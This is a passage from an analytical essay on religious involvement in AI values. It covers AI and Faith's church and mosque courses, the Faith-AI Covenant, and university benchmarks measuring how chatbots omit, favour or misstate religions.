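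Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, told the magazine that it may not make sense to ask whether executives mean what they say. She would look at whether they act ethically and what their business model pushes them to do. Green's reply does not address this, because a sincere company can listen for two days and then follow its incentives. Kadous reports that Anthropic's staff asked the guests to hold them accountable from outside. The guests can't do this well if they don't know what became of their advice. Anthropic could help by publishing the main proposals from each meeting and saying which it adopted and why it rejected the others. The Chatham House Rule would allow this, since the company wouldn't need to name anybody.

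Véliz also worries about the religious tone of Silicon Valley. She thinks it can encourage a tribal mentality that is hard to reason with, and that it gives leaders more power to inspire obedience. Kadous unintentionally illustrates her concern. The guests in April received pocket-sized, cloth-bound copies of the constitution and of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Kadous compared them to scripture. He also argued, admiringly, that Anthropic works less like a company than like a religious order. People who see a company that way may find it harder to criticise. But believers who know how religious institutions go wrong might notice the danger sooner than most, and Brenner's remark about "equal corruption" suggests that at least some would.

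### Courses for churches and mosques

In October 2025, AI and Faith launched Religious Voices and Responsible AI with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), using their grant from the Future of Life Institute. The project was meant to give pastors, imams and religious educators material for teaching their communities about AI, and to help those communities take part in policy debates. For the pilot year, IST chose non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, because those areas have both large religious communities and major technology companies.

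The Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI Partners* lists Ali-Reza Bhojani, who teaches Islamic ethics at the University of Birmingham; Kutter Callaway, a theologian at Fuller Theological Seminary; and Mark Graves of AI and Faith. A steering committee advised on strategy and content. The institute's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) announces thirteen experts but lists fifteen, including Green. The partners said the resources would cover knowledge and truth, accountability and justice, and the safety of fast-moving technologies. They also wanted to discuss the risk of placing too much hope in systems that people do not fully understand.

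There are now two free courses, one Christian and one Muslim. According to the project's website, AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, each has five units that mix technical basics with theological discussion. A group can take one unit a week or do them all in a weekend. In the fifth unit, its members decide how to apply what they learned to particular issues, and the organisers expect them to reach different conclusions. The Christian course comes with a study guide, a moderator guide and videos that cover ethical questions through interpretation of scripture. The Muslim course has a participant handbook, a facilitator guide and slides.

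Keeping the courses separate suits AI and Faith's approach. The Muslim course differs from a Christian one in more than its quotations, and a mosque's members can reason from Islamic sources without first translating them into terms that a church would accept. Separate courses also avoid the blended religion that Brenner feared.

The website credits eight local partners with piloting the material but names seven:

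- Gateway City Church in San Jose
- Lake Avenue Church, Reflection Church and Uncommon Voices Collective in Pasadena
- the IMAN Center in Kirkland, Washington
- Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland
- Zaytuna College in Berkeley

The only published result of the pilots seems to be a recommended time per unit of one to two hours for Christians and one and a half to two for Muslims, based on the groups' feedback and what each community is used to. The partners do not appear to have published how many people took part, how many finished, or what they learned. The pilot groups may also have been friendlier than average, since Jawad Khaki of the IMAN Center sits on the steering committee.

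A simple way to evaluate the course would be to ask participants the same questions about AI before and after it, then check some months later whether they had taken any action, such as writing to a legislator. The follow-up matters more because the project is meant to bring religious people into policy debates. At the launch, the partners also promised an online hub that would point people to public consultations. The website's menu lists a page of additional resources but no such hub.

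The funding is also open to question, because the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and has an interest in bringing congregations into the argument. The freedom groups have in the fifth unit partly protects against this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* page mentions a hope of expanding to other religions, which would give the network a chance to work with Hindu and Buddhist congregations.

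### The Faith-AI Covenant

The roundtable in New York on April 30 was part of a different project, the Faith-AI Covenant. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised it with Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who went into British politics. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), Shields says that regulation can't keep up with AI, and that the goal is a "set of norms or principles" that companies will abide by. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic attended. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable*, a rather promotional article, names nearly twenty participating organisations, but not AI and Faith. The organisers planned further meetings in Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi, Paris and Singapore, and a final summit in Abu Dhabi.

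A covenant needs a single text that every party can sign, whereas AI and Faith has refused since 2018 to speak with a single voice. The covenant has one clear advantage over the separate opinions of 223 experts, which is that people can hold a company to it. If a company signs a rule against, say, designing chatbots to make lonely teenagers dependent on them, anybody can compare its products with that rule.

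A covenant acceptable to Sikhs, Baptists, Buddhists and OpenAI may require little that OpenAI wasn't already willing to do, and it would be voluntary. A covenant therefore makes most sense where the traditions already agree, as they largely do about protecting civilians in war. It is much less suited to abortion or the soul, where AI and Faith's habit of letting people disagree is more honest.

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and was US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such efforts are "at best" a distraction and at worst divert attention from things that really matter. She said Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal principles of ethics, discovered that there were none, and is now trying religion as a way of handling grey areas. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute,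 was more charitable. He saw the companies' outreach as partly public relations, but also as a late recognition of a moral obligation and, in some people, earnest questioning.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the worry about distraction more precise. Baker said that discussions about making AI good assume companies will build it, when people should be asking whether they want it built at all. This criticism applies fairly well to the meetings at Anthropic, where the reported topics were mostly how Claude should behave and what it might be. It applies less to the brief that Green signed, which defended a refusal to allow certain uses of AI. It applies least to the courses, since a congregation that reaches the fifth unit is free to decide that it wants a technology stopped and to tell its representatives so.

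## Tests of chatbots and surveys that bear on the argument

The case for religious input into AI values depends partly on the claims that most of the people AI affects are religious and that AI models neglect or distort religion. Population counts largely settle the first claim. The evidence on the second is newer and comes mostly from researchers at religious universities.

### How many people are religious

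AI and Faith has said that 85% of people claim a religion, which is too high. The Pew Research Center, an American pollster, put the share at 75.8% in a June 2025 report on the decade to 2020. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) uses Pew's figure. The 85% probably comes from Pew's older estimate of 84% for 2010. Pew later lowered that estimate, mostly because it changed how it counts China, where many people visit temples or burn incense without claiming a religion.

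Brenner's figure of three quarters is about right, since Pew's numbers for the network's five religions add up to roughly 74% of the world's people. Christians, Muslims and Hindus make up nearly all of that, while Jews are about 0.2% of the world population.

The 74% figure shows that a company that ignores religion ignores something most people care about. It can't show which values AI should follow, because a Catholic and a Muslim who want opposite answers from a chatbot are both counted in it.

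### The universities behind the tests

Most of the recent evidence on how models treat religion comes from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). Its members are four American universities, listed here with their affiliations from America Magazine (2026): Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). Brigham Young leads the consortium. Deseret News (2025) reported that a summit in Rome called for supporting the universities' evaluation tool. Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Latter-day Saint church, announced the consortium at a later summit, in Athens, in May 2026, according to BYU Magazine's *Gerrit W. Gong Announces AI Group to Address Religious Bias* (2026).

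The money comes from the Simmons Research Endowment and the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which publishes material on Latter-day Saint history. Joshua Coates of the Roberts foundation also co-authored the two papers that tested models. There seems to be no formal tie to AI and Faith. David Wingate, the consortium's academic lead, has spoken at a G20 Interfaith Forum webinar series that is also called "AI and Faith" but is unrelated to the Seattle network.

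### Do chatbots leave religion out?

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models bring up religion when someone asks an ordinary personal or moral question. They call the failure to do so omissive bias.

The researchers started with about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT to build their benchmark. One language model picked out serious personal questions, another cleaned and translated them, and the researchers chose 205. They added 138 from Latter-day Saint materials and from Jewish, Protestant and Catholic contributors. No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist group supplied any. The questions are about matters like grief and honesty, not religion itself.

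Next, 1,125 American adults each rated ten questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, using a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The 150 questions on which people's expectations and the models' behaviour differed most became the AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark.

The researchers asked 27 models each question once, with no other instructions. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini then scored every answer from 0 (no religion) to 4 (mostly religious), and the researchers converted each score to a yes or a no. A single mention of a religion, prayer or a rabbi was enough for a yes.

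Only about 8% of answers passed. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* compares how often people expected religion to come up with how often models mentioned it. On grief and loss, the figures were 59% and 16%. On family, parenting and forgiveness they were 55% and 10%, and on personal ethics 45% and 5%.

In one item, a user who thinks they made "a lot of mistakes in the past year" asks what to do. Human expectation that the answer would mention religion was 63%, but only about one of the 27 models mentioned it. GPT-5.4 advised the user to fix what they could, apologise to the people they had hurt and learn from the rest, and suggested a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor or mentor if the shame was overwhelming. Wingate and colleagues object that this leaves out confession, repentance and absolution, which religions developed for this situation. That objection is fair, but they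 also score the answer as containing no religion, although a spiritual advisor is surely close to a religious leader.

The scoring can also be surprisingly lenient. Slides by CEFE-AI (2026) for the G20 Interfaith Forum show a very long answer about happiness that got full marks for referring to Buddhism, although the reference was only half a sentence long.

The researchers told the filtering model to keep only questions where a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or something like it, then selected those with the largest gaps. Any benchmark built this way will show a large gap, so the 8% does not estimate how often chatbots mention religion in general. A more informative result is the correlation between what people expected and what models did across all 343 questions, which was only 0.257. So models are not very good at bringing up religion where people expect it,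 although people's ratings varied so little between topics that a strong correlation would have been hard to get.

The survey is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) says that most people expect religious perspectives in answers to ethics questions. But the survey was about questions that might come up between "two ordinary people" and did not mention AI. The typical rating was about 3, which meant "maybe", and people can expect something without wanting it. Finding out whether people want religion reflected in AI would require asking them whether a chatbot should bring up religion with someone who hasn't mentioned it.

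One of the paper's examples shows why expectations make a poor standard. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 said 13.8 billion years and gave the evidence. Human expectation of religion in the answer was 65%, and the paper faults GPT-5.4 for omitting creation narratives, although the figure alone answers the question.

The paper reports that models treat religion as philosophy, mentioning it more for abstract questions about death or truth than for practical troubles such as grief and marriage. On the final 150 questions, though, models mentioned religion more often for grief than for meaning or personal ethics. The claim may come from the full set of 343 questions, which the researchers sorted under different headings, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. *JaleesBench* (2026), a paper on whether AI assistants make good spiritual company, repeats the claim.

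Still, the basic finding is believable. Wingate and colleagues also found that Claude's constitution and OpenAI's equivalent document barely mention religion, which fits Kadous's complaint about the constitution. They suspect the omission is a side effect of training that favours secular and therapeutic advice, and don't think the companies are hostile to religion.

### Do chatbots steer people between religions?

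For the second paper, Israelsen and colleagues had a simulated user tell a model that they had belonged to one religion all their life but now felt drawn to another, and ask for its thoughts. The 14 categories, which included atheist and agnostic, made 182 combinations of a religion to leave and one to join, and testing 20 models produced 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1, strongly discouraging the change, to 7, strongly encouraging it. Six people scored a sample of 28 answers, and GPT-5.4 was within a point of the human consensus in 88% of the comparisons.

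The main measure for each religion is the average score when people wanted to join it (J) minus the average when they wanted to leave it (L). If a model averages 5 for joining Sikhism and 3 for leaving it, J − L is 2, and the model favours Sikhism. A model that encourages all conversions equally, or discourages them all equally, gets 0.

No model scored 0 throughout, and Grok 4.20 was the most lopsided. All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. They were 58% more likely to encourage leaving the Witnesses than leaving Catholicism, and 67% less likely to encourage joining the Witnesses than joining Catholicism. On average, models also favoured Baha'i and Sikhism and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism. The Claude models tended to discourage conversion in general, while most others tended to encourage it.

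Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. Averaged together, the models appear to treat it evenly, but a user encounters only the preference of the model they are using. These differences also suggest that companies' later training matters, since the models presumably learned from much the same internet text.

Israelsen and colleagues rightly decline to say whether this is bias. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned failed prophecies and the psychological harm that former members report. GPT-5.4 warned a Protestant about shunning. A well-informed friend might say the same, and it would be odd to demand equal warnings about a religion that doesn't shun people who leave. The unanimous preference for Catholicism is harder to explain this way.

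The test also uses only one opening message, in English, from a user who gives no reasons. In a check on three models, rewording the message changed the scores somewhat, but each religion stayed in roughly the same place.

The two papers' findings are less consistent with each other than the publicity suggests. Models rarely raise religion unprompted, but they respond to it fairly warmly once the user does. On average, they also respond more favourably to an atheist becoming a believer than to the reverse, which is the opposite of what a simple secular bias would produce.

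### Do chatbots get religion wrong?

The consortium's third paper, *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied* (Carty, Fulda and Reade, 2026), reviewed more than 12,000 papers on bias in language models but tested no models itself. Baylor University reports that only 0.2% of those papers address religious bias. That figure probably counts only papers mainly about religion, since several standard bias tests include religion as one category among many.

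Older research found crude prejudice. Israelsen and colleagues recount a 2021 study in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, completed sentences about Muslims with violent text 66% of the time, against 5% to 15% for other religions. Carty and colleagues say that much of this prejudice is gone from later models. Subtler biases remain. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which models simulated debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often, whether the debate was in Arabic, English or Russian.

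Models also make plain mistakes. *JaleesBench* reports that on a test of Islamic law across seven schools of jurisprudence, the best model was right 68% of the time and made things up 21% of the time. *AI and Benchmarks* (Wadsworth, 2026) reports Wingate's finding that newer models sometimes do much worse than their predecessors on about 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine. Wingate also said that far less work exists on Buddhism and Hinduism, partly because a benchmark is easier to write when a religion has one official answer. Keane's worry about religion as a rule book therefore applies to the design of the tests too.

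Michael Graham of The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation, described a separate test at the same webinar. His team put seven of the most-googled questions about Christianity to seven AI platforms, and Christian scholars helped grade the answers by hand. Two platforms nudged users towards Christianity, two nudged them away and three gave a pluralist answer. Graham dislikes the pluralist answers too, because they give each religion about a hundred words and explain none properly. He would have chatbots answer mainly from the tradition that a question concerns and offer other views on request. That would work well for a question about the Trinity, but it doesn't help with the woman's question about abortion, which doesn't belong to any one tradition.

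### AI and Faith's own experiments

AI and Faith has also built and studied religious chatbots, on a much smaller scale. Its *Introducing MidrashBot* presents a chatbot that answers from a 1918 English translation of the Babylonian Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate. Shanen Boettcher, a research fellow and former Microsoft manager, made it with the consultant Jeremy Kirshbaum. The program splits the text into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the user's question, and gives them to a language model along with the question.

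MidrashBot's makers can set how far it may go beyond the text. Asked whether one can ride in an autonomous vehicle on the Sabbath, the strict version replies that it doesn't know, while the looser version attempts an answer. Boettcher wanted rabbis and scholars to guide the choice of setting. He also planned to ask users whether the bot had improved their understanding of the Talmud or confused them. The network looked forward to reporting results but doesn't appear to have published any, so MidrashBot is a demonstration without measurements.

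The same project lists *Truth and Regret* (2023), a seven-page journal article on language models, the Quran and misinformation. AI and Faith gives no figures from it, and the law test is a more useful source of numbers on how models handle Islam.

Boettcher's doctoral research at the University of St Andrews was a qualitative study. In the summer of 2020 he had Jews, Christians, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists and non-religious people ask a voice assistant, two kinds of chatbot and a search engine ten big questions, such as why there is evil. He then interviewed everyone for an hour or two. In Beatrice Institute's *Transcript for Episode 78*, he explains that 60% to 70% of the answers matched each person's own religion and the rest came from other outlooks.

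In AI and Faith's *No Really, Ask Me Anything*, his early impressions were that people liked it. They felt freer to ask a machine awkward questions about other religions, and answers that contradicted their beliefs did not offend them. People who already trusted a device such as Alexa were more positive. Several wanted a "Buddha Mode" or a "Jesus Mode", similar to the separate chatbots Brenner hoped for.

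The answers came from websites claiming to represent each worldview, in a mix that Boettcher arranged, so the study shows how people react to religious answers from a machine, not what answers a machine would generate on its own. The study also predates ChatGPT. Boettcher listened for signs that people meant to act, such as planning to go back to church, but did not check later whether they went. If his impressions hold for today's chatbots, the errors in Islamic law are more worrying, because people may react calmly to a wrong answer from a machine.

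### Mentioning a religion and acting on its values

*JaleesBench* separates what a model knows about a religion, whether it brings the religion up, and what moral character it shows. The CEFE-AI papers are mostly about whether a model brings religion up. A company could get a perfect score on the AllFaith benchmark by training its model to end every answer with "or talk to a priest, rabbi or imam", without changing the rest of its advice.

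The reverse is also possible, as Wingate and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5.4's answer about the year of mistakes scored zero, although its advice was to admit what you did, apologise without excuses, repair what you can and act differently next time. Those are most of the steps of repentance in Jewish teaching, apart from turning back to God.

Even-handedness has a similar problem, because treating all religions alike is itself a value, and some religions reject it. A model that treated every conversion alike would score perfectly on the second paper's measure and would suit Anthropic's aim of drawing on many viewpoints. But a Christian or Muslim who believes that joining their religion saves people has no reason to want the model to treat leaving it the same way.
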